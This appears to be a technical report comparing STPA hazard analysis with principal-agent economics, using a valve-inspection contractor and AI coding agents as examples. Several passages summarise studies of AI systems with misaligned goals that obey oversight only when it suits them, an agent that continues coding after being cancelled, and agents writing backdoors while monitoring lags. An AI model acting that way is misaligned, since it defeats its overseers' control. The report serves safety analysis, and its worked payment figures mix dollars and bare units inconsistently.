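# Principal-Agent Theory as a Complement to STPA for Controllers with Divergent Objectives

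## STPA, agency theory and the question of combining them

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method safety engineers use to identify how a system could cause an accident before one happens. Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party acts for another and the two want different things. Both apply, for example, when a chemical plant pays an outside contractor to inspect its relief valves, which open to release excess pressure before a vessel bursts. The contractor knows the procedure and the danger of a stuck valve, but skips some inspections to save time and money. The plant manager cannot tell from the paperwork which inspections were skipped.

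Nobody in this story is confused or badly trained. A safety engineer would want to find the problem before a valve sticks, and an economist would immediately recognise it as a delegation problem.

### Safety as control

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Older methods such as fault tree analysis trace an accident through a chain of failures, and the usual remedy is to make the parts more reliable or put barriers between failures. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object that many accidents happen without any part failing. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which had to cut its descent engines the moment it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs reported touchdown, but they also gave false signals while the legs were unfolding. Engineers could have expected these signals,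 but the software requirements didn't account for them, so the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, summarises the alternative as the view that inadequate control causes accidents. Control here includes interlocks and maintenance procedures, but also regulation, insurance and individual self-interest. Leveson and Thomas add that the incentives an organisation sets up can partly control how people behave, so the idea of steering a contractor through pay fits within STAMP.

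The basic unit of the model is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the process and its surroundings, and a control algorithm, meaning how it chooses actions based on those beliefs. In people, these are a mental model and a way of making decisions. Actuators carry out the actions and sensors pick up the feedback, though analysts usually leave both out until late in the work.

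In this loop, the contractor is the controller, the relief valves are the controlled process, inspecting and repairing them are the control actions, and the test readings are the feedback. The process model includes the contractor's correct beliefs that a certain valve is due for inspection and that a stuck valve could kill somebody. The control algorithm is whatever leads the contractor from those beliefs to the decision to drive on to the next job without inspecting the valve.

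Control loops can also be stacked, so that one component is both a controlled process and a controller. On an airliner, the automation takes commands from the flight crew and sends its own commands to the brakes and engines. Leveson and Thomas place controllers with more authority and broader goals higher in the diagram. Air traffic control manages the spacing and flow of many flights, a crew manages one flight, and the automatic brakes only slow the wheels. Leveson and Thomas also warn that a downward arrow shows only that the design includes a way to send an instruction, not that the recipient will obey it. Pilots sometimes disregard an instruction for the sake of safety, while the contractor disregards one for a bad reason, and the diagram looks the same in both cases.

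### The four steps of STPA

The analyst first decides what the analysis should prevent. A loss is anything stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as death, pollution or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. The distinction keeps attention on what the designers can influence, which includes a leak but not the wind on the day it happens. For the plant, the loss is death or injury among workers and neighbours, and the hazard is the release of toxic chemicals. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the plant must not release them.

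The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with control actions running down and feedback running up. In the simplest version, the plant manager instructs the contractor, who inspects the valves and reports back. Thomas draws a fuller version for a chemical plant called Oakbridge, where the maintenance manager has to ask the plant manager for time, resources and shutdowns. The plant manager can refuse, and answers to a corporate manager who sets production goals.

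With the diagram in hand, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways:

- the controller does not provide it when it is needed;
- the controller provides it where it does harm;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

An unsafe control action always includes the context that makes it unsafe. In the example, the contractor does not inspect a relief valve when its inspection is due and the vessel is in service. The context must describe the true state of the plant, not what the contractor believes about it, because a mistaken belief is a cause and belongs to the last step. STPA is a worst-case method, so an existing safeguard, such as a possible second valve on the vessel, is no reason to remove an unsafe action from the list at this stage.

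Last, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would not be carried out correctly. In an ordinary scenario for the skipped inspection, the schedule omits the valve and the contractor believes nothing is due. In a scenario where a safe action is not carried out correctly, the contractor orders a replacement valve and the supplier sends the wrong model. The scenario of interest here is one in which the contractor knows the inspection is due and understands the danger, but skips it to save time.

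These scenarios call for different repairs. A corrected schedule would fix the omitted valve, but neither that nor more training would help with the contractor who already had the right schedule. Leveson and Thomas list an inadequate control algorithm among the causes an analyst should consider, so STPA has a category for the contractor's scenario. But "to save time" only begins to explain it. The plant manager would want to know why skipping was the better choice for the contractor, and what would change that.

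### The economics of acting for someone else

That question is an old one in economics. Jensen and Meckling (1976) open *Theory of the Firm* with Adam Smith's 1776 remark that company directors manage other people's money and cannot be expected to watch over it as anxiously as their own. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) dates the early formal work to around 1970 and credits James Mirrlees with the first general treatment of how to motivate someone to work diligently on another's behalf.

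*The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) broadly defines an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. This covers employer and employee, and even the state and the governed. The agent chooses the act that serves the agent best, given the fee on offer. Ross considers the objection that a principal who can predict the agent's response to every fee could simply order the desired act. He replies that the principal would still have to monitor what the agent does, which may cost too much even where it is possible. The plant manager could send an engineer to watch the contractor at every valve, but the engineer could do the inspection instead.

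Jensen and Meckling emphasize delegated authority. The principal hands some decisions to the agent, and if both look after their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always decide as the principal would like. They called the resulting expense agency costs and split it into three parts. The first is the money the principal spends on monitoring. The second is any money the agent spends on bonding, which means giving some guarantee of good conduct, as the contractor would by paying for time-stamped photographs of each valve. The third is the residual loss, which is the cost to the principal of whatever divergence remains. In the plant, it is the harm from inspections that the contractor still skips. They thought it generally impossible to reduce agency costs to zero.

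Three years later Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the problem to the principal's lack of information. A contract cannot depend on an action the principal cannot observe. With full observation, the principal could penalise the wrong action. When observation is incomplete, he proved that in his model any further information about the action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. His example is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run before it breaks down. The valve contractor poses a harder version of the same problem, because a neglected machine soon stops, while a neglected relief valve may go unnoticed for years until the pressure rises.

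Economists divide the information problem in two, and *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) gives the plainest account. In hidden action, also called moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does and cannot infer it from the result, because the result also depends on luck. A plant manager would expect a year without an explosion after careful inspections, and very likely after no inspections at all. Arrow's main example is the doctor, whose diligence the patient cannot check.

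The other half is hidden information, or adverse selection, where the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. The form that matters most here is a hidden type, a lasting trait of the agent such as its goals or abilities. Insurers met this problem early, because people who know they are bad risks buy more cover when everyone pays the same premium. Something similar can happen when the plant tenders its inspection work. The bids do not reveal which contractors are conscientious, and a firm that plans to skip a third of the valves can offer the lowest price. Monitoring the work more closely helps with hidden action, but a hidden type is already present when the plant signs the contract.

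### A first match between the two

The two vocabularies line up fairly well, at least roughly.

| Agency theory | STPA | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Higher controller | Plant manager |
| Agent | Lower controller | Contractor |
| Contract | Control action | Terms of work and pay |
| Signal | Feedback | Inspection reports, spot checks |

STPA and agency theory overlap in substance as well as vocabulary. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, and an STPA analyst would model most of those as control actions. But the match is loose in places. A contract fixes in advance what the agent will receive for which results, whereas a control action may be an order given halfway through the job.

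### AI agents

The word "agent" now has a second meaning, software that plans and acts by itself, which this report always calls an "AI agent". Safety engineers have begun to apply STPA to such software, which sits in the middle of the control structure diagram. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe the AI system as having a dual role. It is a controlled process because people train and monitor it, and a controller because it makes decisions about something else.

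Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, draw a control structure for a coding agent inside an AI company. The controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent, with the company's codebase at the bottom. One unsafe control action they identify is the safety team shutting down an instance of the AI too late, after it has produced harmful output.

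The lower loop is easier to see in a simpler example, the calendar assistant in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The assistant is an AI agent with tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. It repeatedly calls a tool and uses the result in its next step. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then tells the user's colleagues what the appointment is for. The paper's explanation does not require the agent to have a bad motive.

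Researchers also describe the same systems in economic terms. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers AI agents that delegate to other AI agents. It treats the supervising agent as the principal and identifies hidden action and hidden type as dangers. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the principal is whoever delegates authority. The principal may see that forty orders went out but not the actions and reasoning behind them. Giving the AI agent wider rights to act reduces the need for review but increases the residual loss, because more can go wrong.

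### Does STPA need a theory of objectives?

There is a reasonable argument that STPA does not need agency theory. STPA's third step identifies the skipped inspection, and the constraint that the contractor must inspect, whatever the contractor's motive. Leveson and Thomas never assumed that controllers would obey. The counterargument is that the choice of safeguard depends on the motive. A reminder helps a contractor who forgets, but one who would rather not go will dismiss it, and will also learn which valves the plant tends to spot-check.

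Recent work on AI does not settle the matter. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The STPA scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues pick out depend on late monitoring, slow procedures and reviewers who trust the machine too readily. None of them requires an AI agent with a divergent objective, one that would lead it to prefer an action its principal would reject. Both teams chose their scope, so this is weak evidence that STPA could not handle such an objective. It does suggest that an analyst can complete all four steps of STPA without having to describe one.

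Agency theory may not be able to fill this gap. In the basic model, as Holmström sets it out, each side knows what the other wants, so the principal can predict how the agent will respond to a given contract. A plant manager can guess fairly well what a contractor wants, but even among people, practice often departs from the theory. Arrow called the doctor and patient an almost perfect example of the principal-agent relation, then pointed out that doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient gets better. Professional ethics and reputation provide much of the motivation that the models attribute to pay. An analyst using a worst-case method can accept a model that is too pessimistic about most contractors, but a mistake about what the agent wants is a more serious problem. The risk of that mistake is greater with an AI agent, because even its developers may be unable to write down its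 objective.

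## Where STPA puts a controller's goals

A critic might say that STPA has no good way to handle the contractor who knows that a valve is due for inspection and skips it anyway. The claim is easy to test. Once an analyst has listed the skipped inspection as an unsafe control action, the next job is to explain it, and Leveson and Thomas offer four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely:

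- the controller fails physically;
- its control algorithm is inadequate;
- another controller gives it an unsafe instruction or other input;
- its process model is inadequate.

If the contractor fits one of these well, agency theory has little to add at this point.

### Trying to file the contractor

Physical failure is the easiest to rule out. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a computer that runs an airliner's automatic brakes and fails, or loses power, as the aircraft lands. An injury that kept the contractor from reaching the valve might also count, but this contractor is healthy.

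Unsafe input from another controller looks more promising. Suppose the plant manager orders forty inspections in a shift that has time for thirty. The contractor has to skip ten, and the fault lies in the manager's order, which the analyst should already have listed as an unsafe control action one level up. But a contractor with plenty of time may still skip valves to get home early, and then the only suspicious input is the contract. If the plant pays a flat fee per visit and nobody checks the valves, an analyst could list the fee as an unsafe control action by the manager. That would be a good entry, but an analyst would only think of it if they already had some idea of how contractors respond to flat fees.

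An inadequate process model means that the controller believes something false or lacks a belief it needs. Leveson and Thomas trace this to feedback that is wrong, late or missing, or to correct feedback that the controller misreads or ignores. They say a controller may ignore feedback because, for example, it is switched off or busy with another task, or because its process model has no place for the new information. In these cases the information never becomes a belief, so they differ from the case of the contractor, who read the schedule and believed it.

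A process model also includes beliefs about other controllers, such as the contractor's belief that the manager will not check. This belief makes the contractor more likely to skip the inspection, but it is true, so there is nothing in the process model to correct.

Real contractors are often harder to classify. A contractor who has tested two hundred valves and never found one stuck may assume the next one will be fine. This overconfidence is a flaw in the process model. The same contractor may also want to go home. An analyst who finds the first cause may think the explanation is complete and not look for the second.

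The contractor therefore belongs, more or less by elimination, in the control algorithm. Leveson and Thomas say that the algorithm may draw on earlier inputs and outputs and other factors as well as the process model, and that in people it may be shaped by training, procedures and past experience. Incentives could easily be among the other factors. But the flaws that Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to look for come from engineering: a badly specified algorithm, a good specification badly implemented, or an algorithm that was adequate until circumstances changed.

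These questions make sense for brake software, but nobody specified how the contractor makes decisions, and from the contractor's point of view nothing is wrong with how those decisions are made. The example of a human controller has the same limitation. In it, a flight crew sees a fault warning for the brake computer but leaves the computer on because the operating procedures did not say to switch it off. The obvious fix is a better procedure, but the contractor already has a good one.

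In standard STPA, the analyst gives each controller responsibilities that are close to goals. These are assigned while refining the control structure. For example, the flight crew is responsible for deciding when the aircraft needs to brake. Leveson and Thomas derive these responsibilities from the safety constraints, so they describe what the designers want the controller to achieve. Their basic control loop has no entry for the controller's own goals.

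### Disobedience and sabotage

Leveson and Thomas did consider the uncooperative controller. They distinguish control from obedience, and they say that a major goal of STPA is to anticipate how each part of the control structure might behave in unsafe and unexpected ways. Their loss scenarios also cover safe instructions that nobody carries out, such as the plant manager's order to inspect the valve. An analyst who works through both loops therefore finds the skipped inspection twice, once as the contractor's unsafe control action and once as the manager's unexecuted order.

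STPA can also account for people who mean harm. For a security analysis, Leveson and Thomas further ask whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw in a control algorithm, or could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read feedback. In their braking example, the adversary fakes a low wheel speed, and the brake computer concludes that the aircraft has not landed. A contractor who signs off a valve without visiting it similarly gives the plant manager false feedback.

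An adversary is still a poor model of the contractor. An attacker who fakes wheel speed readings presumably wants the brakes to fail. The contractor would much prefer the valve to work, and will inspect it if that seems worth the effort. The usual defence against an adversary is to keep them out of the control loop, but the plant needs the contractor in it.

Safety engineers also have good reason to be slow to talk about motives. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, describes an accident at an oil company in which the operator relied on a level gauge without knowing it was broken. A second gauge's reading was available, but the user interface obscured it. The operator was still found negligent. An investigator who starts from the operator's attitude can easily miss a design fault that would have misled a conscientious operator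 too. For this reason, Stringfellow wanted accident reports to be free of blame so that people could learn from them. However, an analyst used to avoiding questions of motive may look for a design fault when the contractor simply chose to go home instead of doing the work.

### The four classes of scenario

John Thomas, Leveson's co-author, has since made the last step of STPA more systematic. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, has the analyst begin with a few broad scenarios for each unsafe control action instead of hunting for individual causes. There are four classes, and they differ in where the control loop first goes wrong. For the overdue valve they look like this:

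| Class | What goes wrong | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller has correct information and still acts unsafely | The schedule shows that the valve is due, and the contractor skips it |
| 2 | The controller acts unsafely on wrong or missing information | The schedule omits the valve, and the contractor skips it |
| 3 | The controller acts safely, but the action does not arrive as intended | The contractor sends an assistant to the valve, and the assistant receives the wrong valve number |
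| 4 | The safe action arrives, but the process does not respond safely | The contractor inspects and frees the valve, and corrosion jams it again |

The Mars Polar Lander belongs in class 2 because its leg sensors falsely indicated a touchdown. In a class 1 version, the sensors would have correctly indicated that the lander was still in the air, and the software would have shut the engines down anyway.

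Every unsafe action that a controller takes falls into one of the first two classes, because the controller's information was either adequate or inadequate. The contractor knew the valve was due, so the missed inspection belongs in class 1, and the analyst no longer has to place it there by elimination. Thomas treats the controller as a box whose input and output are both fixed. Here the input correctly showed that the valve was due and the output was a missed inspection. The analyst has to explain why the controller would make this decision, which is what the plant manager wanted to know.

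To help the analyst find an answer, Thomas then lists what is inside the controller: its responsibilities, its decision-making, its process model, the way it interprets new information, and its current state, such as a software mode. The analyst also considers any other inputs that might override or conflict with the correct input.

Responsibilities in this model include "desired end states", which are close to what most people call goals. Some responsibilities are fixed by design, and others reach the controller as instructions while it works. The controller may also develop and change its own responsibilities as needed. A contractor whose desired end state has changed from "every valve tested" to "every box ticked" would be an example of such a change.

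Thomas's sample answers are more conventional: the controller follows a default and disregards some of its information, another input makes the action look reasonable, or no other action is feasible. A contractor who could have inspected the valve but preferred not to would have to go under the broader heading of decision-making rationale, without further guidance.

Thomas reports that in eight years of trials in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and software, the new approach found scenarios or causes in every case that people had overlooked. He also suggests that its formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of properties such as coverage. Such a proof could show that the contractor's scenario falls into one of the approach's classes, but not that the analyst has thought of every reason for it.

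Sometimes the contractor's reason for skipping a test does not matter. Thomas advises analysts to look for solutions while the scenarios are still broad, and to add detail only if they find none. Suppose the plant could fit a lock that stops the vessel from starting until somebody has tested its relief valve. The lock would work whether the contractor was forgetful, misinformed or lazy. The motive matters when no such device exists or the plant cannot afford it, because safety then depends on what the contractor chooses to do.

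The class also depends on whose loop the analyst is examining. In the plant manager's loop, the contractor is the controlled process. The manager gave the right order and the contractor received it but did not act on it, so the same missed inspection is a class 4 scenario. Stringfellow uses a software project to explain the overlap. To the project manager, an engineer is an actuator, a means of getting the software written. But the engineer also controls the writing, using a mental model that may differ from the manager's. A divergent objective therefore looks like a bad decision when the analyst examines the lower loop, and like an unresponsive process when the analyst examines the loop above it.

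### Goals in models of human controllers

Other researchers at MIT have gone further and made goals part of the controller itself. Stringfellow's 2010 doctoral thesis lists five things a human controller needs to act safely. The first is an adequate control goal, meaning the purpose or set point the controller is trying to achieve. The others are an adequate control algorithm, adequate models of the process and the organisation, and adequate coordination with other decision-makers.

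In this scheme, a goal may come from a superior or a mission statement, but people may also choose among several goals according to which seems most important to them at the time. This describes the contractor much better than a badly specified algorithm does, because the contractor has an assigned goal, to keep the valves in working order, and a preferred one, to finish early.

Stringfellow also recognizes that engineers cannot assign an operator's personality, tolerance for risk or motivation, but can manage workload and change people's priorities through incentives. A supervisor also needs a mental model of how a human subordinate will respond to each command, both in normal circumstances and under particular pressures or incentives. In the plant, the manager would have to know how the contractor will react to a flat fee, a bonus or a threat of spot checks. An economist could accept this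 as a description of what a principal needs to know before writing a contract, but the manager cannot work out the contractor's reaction from the requirement alone.

Stringfellow drew up the scheme's guidewords, which are prompts for analysts, from accident reports in aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine. Four further accidents required no new guidewords, which suggests that the set covered what such reports contain. Accident reports are a good source on confusing displays and missing communication, but probably a weaker one on private motives, since few people volunteer to an investigator that they skipped a check to get home.

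Megan France's 2017 extension of STPA models how operators interact with the system they control. Harrington's master's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), which Leveson supervised, extends that work upwards to managers and organisations. It also gives goals a fixed place in the diagram by replacing the "current state" in Thomas's controller model with a "current goal" for human controllers.

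The reason for the swap is that people do not have modes as machines do. A vending machine responds differently to the same button depending on whether somebody has paid. Harrington argues that a person's current goal has a comparable effect. Two clinicians with the same information from a patient may choose different treatments because one wants to reduce costs and the other wants to maintain a relationship with a drug company.

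Harrington then writes scenario patterns with blanks for the analyst to fill in. Two of the blanks are for the controller's goal, meaning the state that the controller is trying to achieve, and the system goal, meaning the state that the system as a whole is trying to achieve. Keeping them apart lets an analyst write down a divergent objective directly. Under misaligned goals, there are three class 1 patterns:

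- the controller's goal conflicts with the system goal in the context at hand;
- the controller misinterprets a command from above because it has the wrong goal in mind;
- incentives lead the controller to maximise something other than what is best for the system.

In the last of these, Harrington adds that the controller may have known the result would be unsafe and still believed the action would bring the best outcome for itself. This describes the contractor almost exactly.

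Other patterns take the superior's perspective. In one, a superior sets a requirement to improve performance without realising that the people below will find an unsafe workaround. In another, a superior gives a safe instruction without enough incentive for anyone to follow it through, which is the plant manager's class 4 problem. Harrington illustrates the general difficulty with a hospital that tells its clinicians to acknowledge every laboratory result within an hour. The managers want fewer missed results, but the clinicians want to avoid a reprimand, so they may get into the habit of acknowledging results before properly looking at them.

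Goals can also change from hour to hour. Harrington describes separate patterns for this, including a controller who overlooks correct information while trying to improve some other measure, and one whose information is too weak to prompt a switch to a more urgent goal. The contractor may sincerely care about both safety and an early finish. A hissing valve would probably make safety the priority again, but a stuck relief valve can look exactly like a working one.

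On this evidence, the claim that STPA captures divergent goals poorly is too strong. It is partly true of the basic 2018 method, which gives an analyst little help in finding the contractor. The 2025 patterns already include the contractor, though not prominently. Only four of Harrington's forty-six class 1 patterns come under goals, and many of the rest deal with attention, memory, habit and confusion about who is responsible.

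The longer list creates a new problem, because several patterns can fit the same behaviour. In one pattern, which Harrington classes as optimisation, people trim a safety step to work more efficiently, then trim it further because nothing bad happened last time. A contractor who skips valves could easily be doing this. News of a near miss might change the behaviour of a contractor who drifted into the habit this way, but it would teach nothing to one who always understood the danger. Deciding which explanation is right requires evidence about the contractor, such as whether the skipping stops when somebody is watching.

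### Misaligned goals in studies of AI

STPA studies of AI have also not yet settled where to put a controller's goals. Barrett and colleagues examine a simple loop in which a human controls a system that contains an AI. They chose STPA partly because engineers already use it on systems that include people, who can also be inscrutable, deceptive or malign. They also point to companies, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than any one person.

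Barrett and colleagues describe a loss scenario in which an AI system's goals differ from those its designer intended, and the system complies with control actions only when they support its own goals or at least don't interfere with them. When they work from causes to effects, they classify this as a failure in the human controller's process model, because the human is mistaken about what the AI is pursuing. But when they go through the control loop component by component, they list practically the same scenario under the controlled process.

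They describe two ways the human's belief can become false. In outer misalignment, the developers train the AI with a reward that does not quite match what they want, and their tests fail to show the difference. In inner misalignment, the AI learns during training to pursue something other than what the training was for, and again behaves as expected on the tests.

Both classifications are defensible, since the human has a false belief and the AI has the wrong goal, but they suggest different fixes. If the problem is in the human's process model, the natural fix is better information about the AI. A plant manager who learns that the contractor skips valves now has an accurate process model, but the valves are still untested. To make the plant safer, the manager has to act on that information, for example by changing the contract or replacing the contractor.

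Barrett and colleagues treat reluctant humans differently. They describe people who recognise that they ought to restrict an AI system or take it offline but are unwilling to, perhaps because their organisation depends on it for revenue or because they have staked their own reputations on it. This is effectively a divergent objective, although it is not called one, and it appears under the human's control algorithm, as the skipped inspection did. An AI's wrong goal cannot be listed under the AI's own control algorithm, because the diagram does not show the AI as a controller.

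That follows from the study's scope. Besides alignment, Barrett and colleagues leave out AI controllers, malevolent humans, and the managers and regulators above the human controller, so it would be unfair to treat their classification as a considered theory of where an AI's goals belong. It is still a useful warning to analysts who model an AI system only as a controlled process, since they will have to describe its choices as someone else's mistake or as misbehavior of the process.

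They also include a case where disobedience does not come from bad goals. An AI system that shares the intended objectives may realise that an instruction would create a hazard and decline to follow it. To the human, this looks just like the misaligned system, since in both cases the AI did not follow an instruction.

Carlucci and colleagues provide a better test because their control structure for a coding agent inside an AI company includes the agent as a controller too. They applied STPA and two other safety engineering methods to this case, using only public material.

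One of the others, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that still exist mainly as descriptions. The analyst checks the description for missing controllers, unclear responsibilities and poor coordination. AI companies do not publish a single such description, so Carlucci and colleagues put one together from safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation. They recorded about fifty points concerning completeness and consistency. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model, had no named person or team to carry them out. In the published material, they found someone with authority to expand a model's internal deployment but no one with matching authority to reduce it. Such people may well exist inside the companies, but outsiders need to know who the controller is before they can ask what it wants.

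For the STPA part, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios in the four classes, and a second instance of the model to condense them into 35 general ones. One of these, incentive misalignment, is a class 1 scenario in which somebody recognises the safe action but is inclined to do nothing, because acting would have personal or organisational drawbacks for them. The researchers link it to four unsafe control actions, all by human controllers. In one, a software engineer leaves an AI agent with more permissions than its task requires. In another, the safety team does not shut down an instance that is producing harmful output.

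The AI agent's own unsafe actions get other explanations. The condensed list links one of them, writing code that contains security vulnerabilities or backdoors, to a single scenario, in which a controller has come to trust the process too much and no longer examines its output. This would explain why an engineer misses the bad code, but not why the agent wrote it.

Carlucci and colleagues come closest to describing a divergent objective in the agent with what they call completion or eagerness bias. The controller's learned policy puts finishing the task, or starting quickly, ahead of stop signals and complete instructions. They link this bias, among other things, to an agent that keeps writing code after the engineer has cancelled the task. STPA can therefore express a goal-like tendency in an AI agent. It did so only once in this analysis, but that is weak evidence about STPA, because the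 team warns that help from a language model can skew which scenarios analysts consider.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for harm that arises without any distinct failure. The analyst maps the activities in a system and asks what happens when ordinary variations in several of them combine. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns:

- monitoring, permissions and code review all loosen together over months, under the same pressure to be productive;
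- a new model arrives overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one;
- code and tests written by the agent gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work;
- reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

None of this requires bad intentions, and Carlucci and colleagues say that FRAM does not cover cases that involve them. The method assumes that activities vary because those involved are trying to do a good job in difficult circumstances, not because any of them is working to defeat the safeguards. It would work well for a plant where inspections slip because everyone is overstretched, but would be much less useful for dealing with a contractor who has worked out which valves nobody checks.

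FRAM normally relies on observing how people actually work, which public documents do not show. It also assumes that technology varies very little, and they had to drop that assumption for an AI agent. They did not rank their hazards by severity or likelihood because companies do not publish the data for it. The results are therefore candidates for a company to check against its own operations.

### From a goal to an action

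Suppose an analyst uses the first pattern for misaligned goals in Harrington to write that the contractor's goal of finishing early conflicts with the plant's goal of keeping its relief valves working, because the overdue valve is at the far end of the site. This clearly records a divergent objective, and the plant manager can now ask what the contractor will do next week.

The record is consistent with a contractor who skips every valve, one who skips only the distant ones, or one who skips none while an engineer is on site. The analyst began with an unsafe action and looked for a goal that would explain it. Predicting the action from the goal requires a rule for how the contractor chooses, and the scenario patterns do not contain one.

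Stringfellow comes closest by combining STAMP with system dynamics, which models feedback and delay and can produce working simulations. A simulation could show how small cuts in maintenance add up over the years, but the modeller would still have to specify how a contractor responds to a spot check.

Leveson and Thomas would probably not count this as a defect. They state that a control structure is not an executable model, and that it often includes components, such as humans, that have no executable model. For finding hazards, this is a good answer, because a worst-case method can list the skipped valve as a danger without knowing how often the contractor skips valves.

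STPA is less helpful when the plant has to choose a safeguard. If the manager can check either one valve in twenty or one in ten, the right choice depends on what the contractor saves by skipping a valve and loses if caught. An analyst can record these figures in a comment, but STPA has no procedure for using them. Agency theory uses them in the incentive constraint, under which the contractor will inspect only if inspecting leaves the contractor at least as well off as any alternative.

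"Anything else" covers many of the agent's options, and a principal who overlooks one can make matters worse. Harrington describes an insurer that thought a hospital had too many adverse events, meaning cases in which care harmed the patient. The insurer stopped paying for the extra treatment these patients needed, believing this would give the hospital an incentive to do better. The hospital then had less money to cover its running costs, so it brought in more patients without adding staff or equipment, and the rate of adverse events went up.

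The insurer had a reasonable rule for predicting behaviour, roughly that people do less of what costs them money. But it seems to have considered only whether the hospital would be more careful with the patients it had, not how many patients it would take. An STPA analyst who examined each of the hospital's control actions, including the decision to admit another patient, would have had a fair chance of noticing the omission.

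## Hidden action: what it costs to get safe behaviour that cannot be seen

Economists use a small model of hidden action to express the incentive constraint as a sum of money. The model has changed little in form since the 1970s.

### A contract for work nobody watches

The plant first offers a contract that fixes what it will pay for each result it might observe, and the contractor accepts or goes elsewhere. A contractor who accepts then inspects carefully or hastily, and the plant cannot see which. The result also depends on luck, since a neglected valve may or may not stick this quarter. Finally, the plant observes a result, such as a quarter without an incident, and pays what it promised for it.

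Call the result x and the pay for it w(x). Each result has one probability if the contractor is careful, p(x | careful), and another if the contractor is hasty, p(x | hasty). Careful work costs the contractor c, hasty work costs nothing, and the contractor's best alternative is worth U. The sign Σ means adding up over all possible results. The contractor accepts the job and does it carefully if two conditions hold:

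Participation constraint: Σ p(x | careful) w(x) − c ≥ U

Incentive constraint: Σ p(x | careful) w(x) − c ≥ Σ p(x | hasty) w(x)

The participation constraint requires the agent's average pay for careful work, minus the cost of that work, to be at least as good as the alternative to taking the job. The incentive constraint requires careful work to be at least as good for the agent as taking the job and rushing it. If result x is worth B(x) to the plant, the principal chooses the payments w(x) that maximize Σ p(x | careful) [B(x) − w(x)] while meeting both constraints.

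Economists usually solve this problem by finding the cheapest contract that secures each level of effort, then asking which level is worth its price. *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2026) does this for a company manager. A plant's owners can therefore fully understand the danger and still decide that careful inspection costs too much.

### Risk aversion and limited liability

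Suppose careful inspection costs the contractor $10,000 and its best alternative is worth nothing. The probability of a quarter without an incident is 0.95 if the contractor is careful and 0.75 if it is hasty. If the plant could watch the contractor work, it would pay $10,000 for careful work and nothing otherwise.

Hidden action doesn't necessarily cost the plant more than that. The plant could ask for a deposit of 37.5 at the start of the quarter and hand back 50 if nothing goes wrong. A careful contractor gets back 47.5 on average, which exactly covers the deposit and the cost of the work. A hasty one gets back 37.5 on average, which covers only the deposit. The contractor does equally well either way, and economists conventionally assume that an agent who is indifferent between two actions takes the one the principal wants. The plant then pays 10 on average, the same as if it had watched.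 Harris and Raviv (1979) found that, in general, a principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk.

The result no longer holds if the contractor dislikes risk. One careful contractor in twenty loses the deposit through bad luck, and a contractor who minds that risk will want more than 10 on average. In the model, u(w(x)) replaces w(x), where u measures how much the contractor values money and rises more slowly as pay grows. The principal has to weigh stronger incentives against the extra pay the contractor wants for bearing more risk. In a numerical version of the machine repairman example, Holmström found that the repairman makes half the effort he would make if the owner could observe it, so the machine's expected running time is also halved.

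In a later model, which Holmström describes in his lecture, the agent gets a fixed sum plus a share α of the measured result. The best share is

α = 1 / (1 + r σ² c″)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the measurement, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. An agent who doesn't mind risk gets the full share of 1. Noisier measurement lowers the share, and the agent makes less effort.

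The deposit also fails if the contractor doesn't have 37.5 to hand over. Economists call this constraint limited liability, which *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) defines as the rule that payments only go from principal to agent, or w(x) ≥ 0 for every x. The plant can therefore withhold a bonus but cannot fine the contractor. The rest of the example assumes a contractor who is indifferent to risk but cannot pay a deposit, so limited liability is the only source of extra cost.

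### The price of a quiet quarter

With no deposit, the plant can only offer a bonus, b, after a quarter without an incident. The incentive constraint is 0.95b − 10 ≥ 0.75b, so the bonus must be at least 50. With a bonus of 50, a careful contractor earns 47.5 on average for work that costs 10.

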